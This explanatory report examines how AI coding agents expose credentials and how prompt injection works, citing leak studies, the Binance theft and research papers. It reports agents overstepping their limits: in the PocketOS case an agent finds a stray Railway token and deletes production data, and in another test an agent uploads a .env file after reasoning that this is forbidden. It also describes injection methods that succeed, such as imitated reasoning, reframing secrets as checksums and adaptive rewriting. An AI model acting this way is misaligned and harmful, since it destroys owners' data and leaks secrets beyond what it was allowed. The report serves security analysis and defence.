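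"Leaking" is a loose word for what happened in the ten sessions, because an agent reading a secret does not by itself mean that a stranger obtained it. The harm depends on where the passwords went. If they stayed in a transcript on the developer's own computer, they would be visible mainly to people who could already read the variables. If they ended up in a public repository, anyone could use them until their owner replaced them. The company that runs the model would normally receive them too, because the agent sends it whatever it reads.

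The agent's confession is also weaker evidence than a log of its commands. A model can list the commands still in its context, but its explanation of why it ran them is just more generated text. An agent that starts each session afresh has no record of the previous nine, so the count of ten probably comes from stored transcripts or monitoring software. This lack of memory may help explain the repetition. Udinmwen reports that agents ignore past warnings. A warning typed in one session is gone by the next unless someone saves it in an instruction file.

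### From one name to the whole file

In a hypothetical example, a developer asks an agent to review a change to the code that sends invoices. The code refers to a setting for the mail server, but the file that should define it is missing. Programs often take such settings from environment variables, so the agent runs a command that lists them. The agent needs only the name of one variable, but the command returns every variable's name and value, including the database password.

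Many developers would run the same command, and the values would soon scroll off their screens. When an agent runs it, the values are added to the text sent to the model. Unless the model runs on the firm's own machines, this sends the database password outside the firm, and each later step of the session sends it again.

Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, describes how an agent can put a live key into code. A developer asks the agent to connect a program to an outside service. The agent opens the project's `.env` file, where developers commonly keep keys, to find the key's name. The live key is then in the model's context, and the model may write it into a configuration file, a test or a commit (a saved set of changes) instead of a placeholder.

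Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI generated code how coding agents leak credentials* gives two reasons why a model might write secrets into code. Models were trained on public code that often contained secrets, and they tend to produce code that runs rather than code that is secure. The second reason seems especially relevant to agents, which often run their code and change it until it works, because a test that fails with a placeholder will pass with the real key. Endor Labs' explanation is plausible but hard to check from outside, and the company sells security tools.

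Radware's *The New .env* points out that a key in the context can also end up in a log, in the agent's long-term notes or in the input to another tool. An agent checking whether a service works may put the key into a web request, and an agent writing a review may quote the line that contains it. Code reviews have already exposed other private material. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) reports that AI-assisted reviews exposed internal images from more than 300 organisations in public repositories, where the firm Glow found them.

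### Measuring what the agent reads

*LLM Coding Agents Are Munching Your Secrets* (Roleke, 2025) measured the first step, in which the agent sends the secret to the model's provider. Roleke put realistic fake secrets in the usual places in six open-source projects, then had Codex and Claude Code work on the projects. A program between the agents and their providers recorded every outgoing message.

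When Roleke asked for help setting up the project, every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. This is unsurprising because setup involves the project's configuration. When asked to add a small feature, the agents had less reason to look at the configuration and sent fewer secrets, but for most projects, every agent still sent at least one.

Roleke then repeated the setup request and told the agents not to leak any secrets. Claude sent more secrets than before. The wording may partly explain this, because an agent could take "leak" to mean publishing a secret, which would not rule out opening the file. In the last prompt, which was harder to misread, Roleke asked for a small feature and told the agents never to open the `.env` or `.yml` configuration files. They still opened some. Roleke guesses that agents "forget" the instruction partway through the task.

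Agents in these tests readily picked up secrets that their tasks didn't require, but the sample was small and the models are now more than a year old. Roleke counts a secret as leaked once the provider receives it, which exposes it much less than a public commit does. Roleke also co-founded a company that sells a gateway for removing credentials from messages to providers.

Cyberhaven, a data security company, tested agents that had permission to publish externally. The agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). Confidential information includes more than credentials, so the result doesn't measure how often agents publish passwords.

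### Passwords saved with an approved command

Sometimes the program around the model stores the secret. Claude Code asks before it runs certain commands. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the approved command in a settings file inside the project. If the command contains a password, so does the file, and a developer who uploads the whole project to a public repository also publishes the password.

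The security firm Apiiro searched GitHub for these leaks and found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) places 1,122 of them in the local settings file. Another 1,160 were in a shared settings file, in the repositories' history, and in transcripts of agents' chats that developers had stored with their code. Through those transcripts, a password that an agent only displayed can later become public.

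Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that developers had typed the secrets into commands they then approved. A security professional writing for ironPeak admits uploading such a file, which contained database passwords and API keys, after glancing at each command for half a second before approving it. The developer had agreed to let the command run but probably did not realise that this also saved the password in the project.

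### What GitGuardian's doubled rate means

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, counted about 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The count covers code written with and without AI. Secrets for AI services, such as keys to a model, rose by 81% to 1,275,105, which mostly reflects an increase in the number of people using those services.

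Commits made with Claude Code's help had a leak rate of 3.2%, against 1.5% for all public commits. People often repeat this as a finding about AI-assisted code in general, but it covers one product. Docker also writes that code written with an agent leaks at twice the rate of code written without one, which misdescribes the baseline, since the 1.5% includes the Claude Code commits. The error makes little difference. If Claude Code had helped with 5% of all commits, a share chosen only for illustration, the remaining commits would have a rate of about 1.4%.

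Any such comparison depends on identifying which commits an AI helped write. Coding agents often sign their work, for example with a line in the commit message that names the agent as co-author or a note that begins "Generated with". Radware looked for these signs in its own study. GitGuardian gives its two rates without describing how it identified Claude Code's commits. If it relied on signatures, its baseline also includes commits from developers who removed the signature or pasted in code from a chat window. The Claude Code group would consist of developers who left the signature in place, and they may check their commits more or less carefully than others do.

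Even with perfect identification, the gap would not show that the agent caused the leaks. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool, because developers still decide what to upload. According to a summary of the findings in CIO Influence, AI tools have also brought people without formal training into programming, and they may ignore a warning or tell the agent to include a key. These people might leak as many secrets without an agent, if they could write the program at all. Claude Code's users may also build more programs that need keys.

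The size of commits could matter too. Radware reports that GitGuardian's 2025 count covered 1.94 billion commits. Dividing 28.65 million secrets by that number gives 1.48%, almost exactly the baseline, so the rate may be the number of secrets per hundred commits rather than the share of commits that contain one. If so, a developer whose agent puts a whole feature in one commit would have a higher rate than one who spreads the same code, with the same single key, over five commits.

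A fairer test would follow the same developers on similar projects with and without an agent, and count secrets per line of code. Until someone does that, the doubled rate is a good reason to check Claude Code's public commits more carefully, but it doesn't reliably show how many secrets the model itself copied. The mechanism Docker describes could account for some of them.

### Keys that people typed for the agent

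In 2026, researchers at Radware, which sells protection for agents, searched about 100,000 agent instruction files from some 45,000 public repositories for credentials. Their deliberately broad search flagged 24,441 files. A language model sorted the findings into real secrets, low-value ones and false alarms, and the researchers checked by hand every finding it had not dismissed.

Radware was left with about 100 valuable secrets for outside services and about 300 weaker ones, such as passwords for test systems. Only 0.69% of the 14,289 files named AGENT.md contained a secret of either kind, as did 0.48% of those named GEMINI.md, the file that Gemini CLI reads. However, when Radware sent harmless requests to the services that allowed it, 60% of the keys it could test this way still worked, including keys to production databases.

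The researchers also traced each secret to the commit that introduced it. Only 10% of those commits showed a strong sign of AI authorship, and 16% contained any mention of AI. Radware concludes that people entered more than 80% of the keys themselves. In its example, a troubleshooting note marks a placeholder as wrong and gives the author's working key as the correct version. In two-thirds of the affected repositories, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation, which suggests that the author included it for the agent.

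The conclusion is probably right for most of the files, but the evidence for "more than eight out of ten" is weaker than it sounds. An agent can write a key into a file that its user later commits without any signature, and Radware would count that key as typed by a person. This could happen with the agents Radware's study mentions that save keys under a heading for added memories. The summary of a talk on the Australian Cyber Conference's programme, *How AI agents are leaking your secrets* (2026), describes agents uploading `.env` files and configuration data to public repositories by themselves, but gives no rate to compare with Radware's.

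GitGuardian's and Radware's findings can both be true, because GitGuardian compared leak rates for commits of every kind, while Radware examined who had put the keys into one type of file. Neither measured how often an agent reads a secret and then repeats it somewhere public. A person's mistake can also lead to an agent's. When someone types a key into an instruction file, the agent can read it without searching for it and may then repeat it elsewhere.

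Even when a coding assistant leaks a secret by accident, a thief can find it later. GitGuardian found that 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The owner has to replace a leaked secret, because deleting it from the current version of a file leaves it in the repository's history.

### A token that the agent found and used

An agent can also do damage with a stray credential without disclosing it to anyone. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. The count covers many kinds of damage, but one well-known case from 2026 depended on a credential.

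NHI Mgmt Group's *AI agent secret sprawl exposes the real failure in runtime access* describes a case at PocketOS, a software company. A coding agent was working on a task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it got a credential error. It searched its workspace for a key that would work and found an API token for Railway, a cloud hosting service. With that token, the agent deleted the company's production data and backups in nine seconds.

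The credential error was a form of access control, whatever its cause. A new employee who got the same error might have asked a colleague for access. The agent treated it as an obstacle to finishing the task, much as the assistant in the TechRadar story treated its missing file. In both cases, the search turned up far more than the task needed. Railway received a valid token and carried out the deletion.

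Tymshare staff had deliberately given Hardy's compiler the licence it misused, whereas the PocketOS agent had picked up the token from its surroundings. Aembit, which sells access controls for software, writes that the agent "guessed, overreached, acted without being asked" and then confessed to all of it. This description focuses on the agent's conduct, but anyone who found the token could have used it to make the same deletion.

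McDaniel (2026) argues in *AI Insider Threat*, written for GitGuardian, that even if a company carefully limits the identity it gives an agent, keys in environment files, logs and logged-in command-line sessions let the agent act as someone else. At PocketOS, tighter limits on the staging credential would not have helped, because that credential had already failed.

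## Binance's internal AI tool used from a hijacked computer

At PocketOS, an agent found and used a stray token without anyone attacking the company. In October 2026, thieves used the internal AI tool of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, to break into two engineers' computers. They then found a stray token and moved about $6.34 billion out of the exchange in under four hours.

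Binance published a preliminary report on 3 November, five days after the theft. It describes no prompt injection. The attackers controlled an employee's computer, so they could use the AI tool directly and didn't need to hide instructions in something it would read.

### The advert and the job interview

In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team clicked on a malicious search advert and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on a Mac. The report, which Muncaster (2026) quotes at length in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, calls this person Engineer A. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, adds that the engineer wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance detected the malware, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials, but by then the attackers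 had learned what work Engineer A did and who else was on the team.

In September, someone posing as a project director contacted another engineer, Engineer B, through a legitimate job-hunting site. A supposed HR representative held the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to build trust. Engineer B also met the supposed chief executive of the fictitious company. Near the end of the second interview, Engineer B was told to download a coding assignment onto a work computer.

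The assignment contained code that ran while Engineer B was setting it up. The code replaced part of a legitimate development tool with a malicious version that took commands from the attackers' server. Binance's security software did not detect it, and the attackers removed traces of how they had got in. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without interfering with work.

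The FBI blamed the theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-sponsored group, and North Korea denied it. Binance says it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts in 2026.

### From the AI tool to the wallets

On 20 October, the attackers used Engineer B's computer to access an internal AI tool, which helped them take over the computers of Engineer A and a colleague, Engineer C. On Engineer A's computer they found a container deployment token, which let its holder start a container inside Binance's systems. A container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run.

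Binance had changed Engineer A's credentials in June, so it must have either issued the token later or missed it during the clean-up, much as Cline's staff missed their exposed npm token.

Between 17:15 and 19:56 on 29 October, the attackers logged in to Engineer C's computer, deployed a container with the credentials they had stolen from Engineer A, and started a malicious script. It targeted the service that signs transactions for Binance's wallets. Moving cryptocurrency out of a wallet requires a signature made with the wallet's private key, a long secret number. An exchange handles withdrawals all day, so it keeps some wallets, known as hot wallets, connected to the internet and has software sign for them.

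The attackers could apparently get the service to sign for them, so they did not need to steal a key. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. The signing service itself looks like a confused deputy, since it had authority over the wallets and used that authority for a program that intruders had started. It isn't clear how the service decided which requests to trust.

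The first transfers began at 20:05 UTC. Within four minutes, five hot wallets had sent 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP to an address the attackers controlled, and others had sent large amounts of two more currencies. Greig puts this first wave at almost $400 million. An internal alert prompted Binance to investigate, but the attackers took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin and then made 50 more transactions by other means. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the last unauthorised transfer at 23:56.

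Binance suspended withdrawals, but some transfers still went through. During the attack, it also had to work out how to revoke the authorisations the attackers were using. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) cautions that frozen assets are not the same as money returned to customers, whose losses Binance has promised to cover.

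### What Binance disclosed about the tool

Little is public about the internal AI tool. The attackers reached it from Engineer B's computer and used it to take over two more computers. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, and has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

No published account of the report names the tool or the model behind it. It may have been an agent that could run commands, or a chatbot that could only search and answer questions. It is also unclear whose permissions it used, what it could reach on other employees' computers, whether a person had to approve its actions, and what the attackers asked it to do. Without these details, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether a model made any decision that mattered to the attack.

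The word "compromised" could mean that the attackers altered the tool so that it delivered malicious code to the colleagues who used it, as the altered Cline package did, or that they used the unaltered tool through a hijacked login. Muncaster writes that they "accessed" it, which fits the hijacked login slightly better. Rebuilding the access controls suggests that Binance thought the tool had allowed too much, but after a theft of this size a company would probably rebuild everything the attackers had touched.

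Binance's statement of 30 October, issued within hours of the theft, mentioned one engineer's laptop but no AI tool. The account expanded considerably over four days and may change again.

Some coverage gives the tool a larger role than the report does. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, begins by saying that the hackers used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets, but goes on to explain that they used it against two developers' systems and attacked the signing service nine days later with stolen credentials.

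The attackers got in after Engineer A installed a tampered program from an advert and Engineer B downloaded and ran a stranger's coding test. Neither download fits the definition of vibe coding, which means letting an AI write software with little checking. Landymore (2026) nevertheless blames vibe coding in the headline, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Makhana Mornings is more careful, noting that the report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft.

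### What a hijacked login gains from an agent

Someone who takes over an employee's computer can normally reach whatever that employee can reach. If the company's agent works only with the employee's permissions, the intruder gets no new access by using it, but may save a lot of time. An agent connected to the company's documents and chats could, for example, tell the intruder in minutes where the deployment instructions are kept and who looks after which system, and the searches might look like the employee's ordinary work.

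The danger is greater when an agent has more access than the people who use it. Suppose a company has an IT assistant that can install software on any employee's laptop. A thief who has taken over an accountant's computer asks the assistant to put a remote-control program on the payroll manager's laptop. If the assistant checks only that the request comes from a logged-in employee, it will install the program, although the accountant could never have done so alone. The assistant has ambient authority over every laptop, and a thief can use that authority by hijacking any employee's account. A check of the accountant's own rights, like the one Quarkslab added to its medical assistant, would protect the payroll manager.

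At Binance, an engineer's login should not have been enough to control two colleagues' computers. Perhaps the AI tool could do things on those computers that Engineer B could not, in which case its permissions were at fault. Or perhaps the attackers used the tool to find a way in, such as a password in an old message. In that case, the tool might have worked as intended, and the mistake would have been leaving the password where Engineer B could read it.

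Training a model to resist prompt injection would not have addressed either problem. The model could still have refused an obviously harmful request, but the attackers may not have needed to make one, since engineers often ask for help finding a colleague's documentation or running a script on another machine.

Two weeks before the theft, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, advised organisations to give each AI agent its own identity and limited privileges, and to log its important actions. A separate identity helps investigators distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's. But it does not by itself limit an intruder, and it can give the intruder more access if the agent's privileges are broader than the employee's.

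### Ori Segal's argument

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, argues that the new element in the attack was the victim's use of AI, not the attacker's. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad, and says "None of it required a model." Security experts have spent years asking what hackers could do with AI, but in Segal's view few have asked what hackers could do with the AI tools inside the companies they attack. Segal calls this the first large incident to raise that question in public.

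Segal is right about the other steps. Greig notes that the tactics resemble dozens of North Korean attacks over the past five years, and many of those predate companies' use of agents. The steps therefore didn't require AI, but the attackers could still have used a model to write the recruiter's messages or the malware, and nothing public rules that out.

The step that Segal singles out may not have required a model either. If the tool had standing access to employees' computers, the attackers could have done the same with ordinary remote-administration software, which IT departments have used for decades, and only the kind of program with that access would be new. If the tool worked out a route to the wallet team from Binance's internal documents, or wrote the commands that took over the two computers, the model did something older software could not. Segal's claim of novelty depends on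 which of these happened, and Binance hasn't said. Either way, it is sensible for a company to ask what an intruder could do with its agents.

Cybore sells a system that looks for suspicious activity during video calls, so Segal has more to gain commercially from drawing attention to the fake interview than to the AI tool. Segal's main practical advice is to run unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine. If Engineer B had done that, the assignment would probably never have reached the work computer or the AI tool.

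Segal also points out that an employee who becomes suspicious of such an assignment has to admit to job hunting to report it. If the employee delays reporting for that reason, the thief can keep using the employee's account, and any agent available through it, for longer. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance.

### How much of the loss the tool explains

The attackers followed one path to the money, and blocking any step would have closed that path. In that sense the AI tool was as necessary as the interview or the token, so it would be meaningless to assign each a percentage of the $6.34 billion. But we can still ask whether the attackers could have succeeded without the tool, and what determined how much they took.

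The attackers could probably have reached the wallet team another way. In June, an advert had been enough to get malware onto Engineer A's computer. By 20 October, they had also controlled Engineer B's computer for nearly three weeks, if not longer, and could have used it to send colleagues a malicious file.

The tool may still have made the attack harder to notice. Binance caught the June intrusion, but there is no report that it noticed the October one during the nine days before the theft. If Binance's monitoring treated the AI tool's activity as normal, using the tool could have given the attackers more time than another method would have. This is speculation, but it is the best argument for giving the tool a large share of the blame.

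The size of the loss depended much more on the token and the wallet controls. Engineer A's computer held a token that could deploy a container with access to the signing service, so taking over the computer put the wallets at risk. A token with narrower permissions might not have allowed that deployment, and a short-lived one might have expired before 29 October, though the attackers could have waited for a new one.

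The signing service then allowed almost $400 million to leave within minutes. Binance says the attackers used "an advanced transaction-authorisation method", so they may have got around limits in the service. About 94% of the loss came after this first wave, so stopping every transfer at 20:09 would have reduced the loss by more than 90%, even with the same misuse of the AI tool. No company could realistically react that fast, but the transfers continued for almost four hours, partly because Binance had no ready procedure for revoking the authorisations.

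### The independent reviews

Greig reported on 3 November that Binance had hired a security company to check its findings. Three weeks later, *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reported that Binance had engaged Google's Mandiant and two other security firms, SlowMist and Verichains. *Vietnamese cybersecurity firm selected to review Binance security after $6.3bn heist* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) describes Verichains' task as a comprehensive independent security review. None of the three firms had published findings by the end of November.

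The reviews by Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains may not explain what the AI tool did. According to iProUP's *Binance contrata a Mandiant, SlowMist y Verichains para otra revisión de seguridad* (2026), the firms will validate Binance's current security infrastructure and assess how well prepared it is for the future. Binance has already rebuilt the AI tool, so a reviewer could find the new version sound without establishing what the old one allowed an intruder to do.

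## Experiments on why models obey planted text

The thieves at Binance controlled an employee's computer, so they could give the AI tool their own requests. An attacker who can only leave text on a web page or in an email needs the model to treat that text as an instruction. The stronger models rarely do so when the text is a plain command, but in several experiments from 2026 they often obeyed after researchers changed the wording. Two papers offer possible explanations for this.

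### How a model registers who is speaking

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined what the markers that separate the user's request, tool results and other parts of the text do inside the model. They distinguish five roles: the system prompt, the user, tool output, the model's answer, and the model's reasoning, which many current models write out before they answer. Developers train models to follow the user, to use tool output only as information, and to act on the conclusions of their own reasoning.

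A model might ignore a command on a web page because it registers that the text came from a tool and is therefore only information, or because it recognises a familiar kind of attack, such as a request to upload a file of passwords. Knowing the source would protect the model however the command was worded, but recognising attacks fails once an attacker finds wording unlike the examples in its training.

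As a model reads, it converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers. The researchers made five copies of each of 250 passages of ordinary web text and put a different role's markers around each copy. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the markers from these numbers. Because the words were the same in all five copies, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The trained probe estimates how likely each role is for each token in new text. The researchers call the estimate for the user role "Userness".

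The researchers first tried the probe on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI publishes for anyone to run. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning scored an average of 85% as reasoning. With no markers, it scored 83%. When the researchers put user markers around the whole conversation, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The style of the text affected the model's internal state much more than the markers did.

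An agent faces the same conflict when a tool result contains text that sounds like a user. To imitate this, the researchers put tool markers around 200 conversations and measured the users' messages in four models:

| Model | Userness with user markers | Userness with tool markers | Score as tool output with tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
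| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the models had relied on the markers, Userness would have dropped to about zero in the third column. Ye and colleagues call this failure to rely on the markers role confusion, and argue that text that sounds like a role gains that role's authority. This may be why Invariant Labs' planted WhatsApp message worked only after the researchers made the surrounding data appear to have ended, although they did not examine the model's internal state.

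Position mattered as well as style. In gpt-oss-20b, text at the start of a conversation scored as system prompt even without markers. When the researchers placed the real system prompt 100 tokens further in, with its markers, its system-prompt score was only about 5%.

### The secret file and the Wikipedia pages

Ye and colleagues also tested whether agents would give up a secret. They gave an agent a command line and a folder containing a `.env` file, and asked it to summarise a Wikipedia page. They had hidden a command in each of 100 pages to find the file and upload it to an outside site, and had worded the command like a request from the user. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5.

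With the plain command, gpt-oss-20b tried to send the file for 26% of the pages, and the other models for 0% to 2%. In a second version of each page, the researchers followed the command with a paragraph that imitated the model's reasoning and concluded that the upload was allowed. Each model then tried to send the file for 56% to 70% of the pages.

In one of these runs, the user had told the agent to beware of malicious commands in the page. The agent noted in its reasoning that uploading secrets was not allowed, then uploaded the file anyway. The researchers used another model to judge the transcripts, and it counted any attempt to send the file, even if the upload failed.

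To find out which part of the imitation mattered, the researchers tested chat requests for harmful information, where the same trick worked. An absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, against 63% for a plausible one. Rewriting the argument in ordinary prose cut success from 61% to 10%, and lowered the text's score as reasoning in gpt-oss-20b from 79% to 29%. The models apparently weren't responding to the argument's content at all. This is good evidence that style matters, but it comes from chat requests, and file theft may depend on other things too.

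### Whether role confusion predicts a leak

To test whether the probe's score predicts what the agent will do, the researchers ran 1,000 further attempts with gpt-oss-20b and 10 Wikipedia pages. They kept the upload command the same but varied the text around it, using 212 templates. Some templates claimed that the command came from the user and others that it came from a tool. The researchers measured the command's Userness before the model produced any output. The success rate rose from 2% in the group of attempts with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

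The researchers used a regression to check whether templates that name the user are better attacks for some reason other than Userness. It separated the effect of Userness from that of the role a template claims, and Userness still predicted success. According to the fitted equation, a template claiming to come from the assistant would succeed about 10% of the time if the command had a Userness of zero, and about 70% of the time if it had a Userness of one half.

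Even so, the researchers changed the text and observed both the internal state and the agent's behaviour, and the new wording could have affected each separately. A more direct test would change the internal state but not the text, and see whether the behaviour changed. The 1,000 attempts also used the model that the plain command had worked on most often.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist plain commands because they have memorised what attacks look like. That would explain why most of the models ignored the plain command on the Wikipedia pages but followed it when it came with unfamiliar text. For GPT-5 and o4-mini, however, the conclusion rests only on their behaviour, because outsiders can't run a probe inside them.

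### Plain and reframed requests

An attacker can make a leak look like a routine part of the job instead of imitating the user or the model's reasoning. Rahman and Kim (2026) tested this in *The Framing Gap*. They gave an agent a fake access token and asked it to summarise a web page, with a rule against showing the token to the user or sending it anywhere except one trusted server. After reading the page, the agent could take one action, either finishing with a message or sending data to an address. The tools only recorded what it tried to do. An attack counted as successful if the agent leaked the token after reading a page with the planted text but not after reading a clean one.

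The plain attacks came in ten types, including direct commands, hidden text, encoded instructions and urgent appeals, and GPT-4o leaked the token in none of the 200 trials. The reframed attacks had the same aim, but presented the token as something the task required, such as a checksum or a configuration value, or gave the attacker's server a name resembling the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of those trials, and in one it described the attacker's server as "the trusted collector".

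| Model | Plain attacks | Reframed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the last four models are small enough to run on a personal computer, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. The rates also depend heavily on which pages the researchers wrote. For GPT-4o, two of the eight pages in the reframed set worked every time, and three never did, including a comparison page with no reframing. Success ranged from 0% to 100% across five rewrites of the checksum page, and thirteen new pages with other pretexts never worked in 130 trials. The experiments still show that some wordings reliably get a secret out of a model that ignores every plain request for it.

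### Removing the secrecy rule

Rahman and Kim then asked whether the reframed pages worked by persuading GPT-4o to break its rule about the token. If so, the rule must have been what stopped the plain attacks, and those attacks should start to succeed without it. The researchers deleted the rule and ran both sets again:

| GPT-4o | Plain attacks | Reframed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| With the secrecy rule | 0% | 31.9% |
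| Without the secrecy rule | 0% | 38.1% |

The plain attacks still failed every time, so something other than the rule had been stopping them. Rahman and Kim infer that reframing makes the model confuse instructions with data and does not defeat its alignment, meaning its disposition to keep a secret when told to. On their account, GPT-4o ignored a plain request to send the token because it looked like an outsider's instruction, regardless of the rule. It followed a reframed request because that looked like part of the summarising task, so the attacker had no refusal to overcome.

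The rise from 31.9% to 38.1%, or 10 more leaks in 160 trials, is weaker evidence than the zeros. An earlier run of the same pages, also with the rule in place, produced 64 leaks against 51 in this one, so two identical runs differed by more than the runs with and without the rule. (The paper describes the difference between the identical runs as about 13 percentage points, but 13 trials in 160 is 8 points.) The experiment can't show whether the rule does nothing or prevents a modest share of leaks.

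A more serious problem is that developers also train models to protect credentials, and removing the rule from the prompt does not remove that training. The training could be why GPT-4o ignored plain requests with or without the rule.

Rahman and Kim also took a page that worked and changed only what it called the token. GPT-4o leaked the token in all 10 trials when the page called it a signature, but in none of 20 when the page used names for a credential. If safety training made GPT-4o wary of words such as "API key", the reframed pages succeeded by avoiding those words, which could fairly be called getting around the model's alignment. However, in a separate check of the pages that failed, GPT-4o made no outbound call at all. It seems to have ignored the instruction, which fits Rahman and Kim's account slightly better than a refusal would have.

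The wording of the rule also mattered. GPT-4o leaked nothing in 120 reframed trials when the rule forbade sending the token "in any form". So the model could apply a secrecy rule to these requests, but it didn't treat the original, narrower rule as covering a checksum. It failed to recognise that sending the checksum amounted to disclosing the token, which is a different error from mistaking a web page for the user.

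The comparison therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Reframing didn't work by getting GPT-4o to override its written rule, but it may still have avoided triggering caution that the model learned in training. Testing the same pages on one model before and after its safety training would help settle whether it did.

Applying the other paper's role probes to the reframed pages could also help, using a model whose internals can be inspected. If the planted text scored as user text, role confusion would explain both sets of results. If it scored as tool output and the agent obeyed it anyway, the model would be identifying the text's source correctly but giving it too much authority. The second outcome seems quite possible, because agents often have good reason to follow directions in a tool result, such as the setup steps in a README file.

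Later work fits the idea that successful attacks look like part of the task. *SecPO* (2026) describes a model trained to resist injection. In one set of tests, 140 attacks still worked against it, and in 75 of those the model also finished what the user had asked for, so the attack had added a step to the job without replacing it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *BrowseSafe++* that models often follow planted text they can recognise as an attack. They gave fifteen models web pages with planted instructions, once as part of a task and once with a request to classify the page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the instructions during the task, it flagged the same page as an attack when asked to classify it. Models may not consider whether a page is an attack while they are working on a task.

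### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Ye et al. and Rahman and Kim mostly tested fixed attacks, in which researchers don't revise the planted text after seeing how the agent responds. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses each failure to revise the text. Real attackers can often do this, because they can run the same agent on their own computers before they plant anything.

Chen and colleagues measured the difference with injections that had appeared on real websites. For each of 1,024 tasks, they first gave the agent a page with the original injection. If it failed, one model examined why and others rewrote the planted text, leaving the user's task and the rest of the page alone. They allowed up to 64 attempts per task. The last column covers only attacks that required the agent to change something, beyond altering its answer to the user:

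| Agent's model | Original injection | Adapted, all goals | Adapted, goals that require a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

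A model's score on fixed attacks barely predicted how it would do against an attacker who adapts. Kimi K2 resisted the original injections better than Sonnet 5, but it followed adapted ones three times as often. The models differ most in the last column, which is probably the closest to credential theft because an agent usually has to take an action to leak a secret.

The rates also depend on what counts as success. In the separate test of whether models follow injections they can recognise, Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the planted text on about 20% of pages, compared with the 2.1% rate in the table. Any response that followed the injection counted in that test, whereas the table includes only attacks that achieved a preset goal. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, ran the study with two universities and used it to present its own injection detectors, which do not affect the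 rates in the table.

### Rates for recent models

Model developers publish their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. Digital Applied (2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, and 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, for adaptive attacks on coding tasks with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company.

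OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results from August 2026. GPT-Red succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77% of indirect ones. Its indirect attacks on two related models, Terra and Luna, succeeded 3.32% and 2.94% of the time. These rates are per attempt, so an attacker who keeps trying has a better chance than the percentages suggest.

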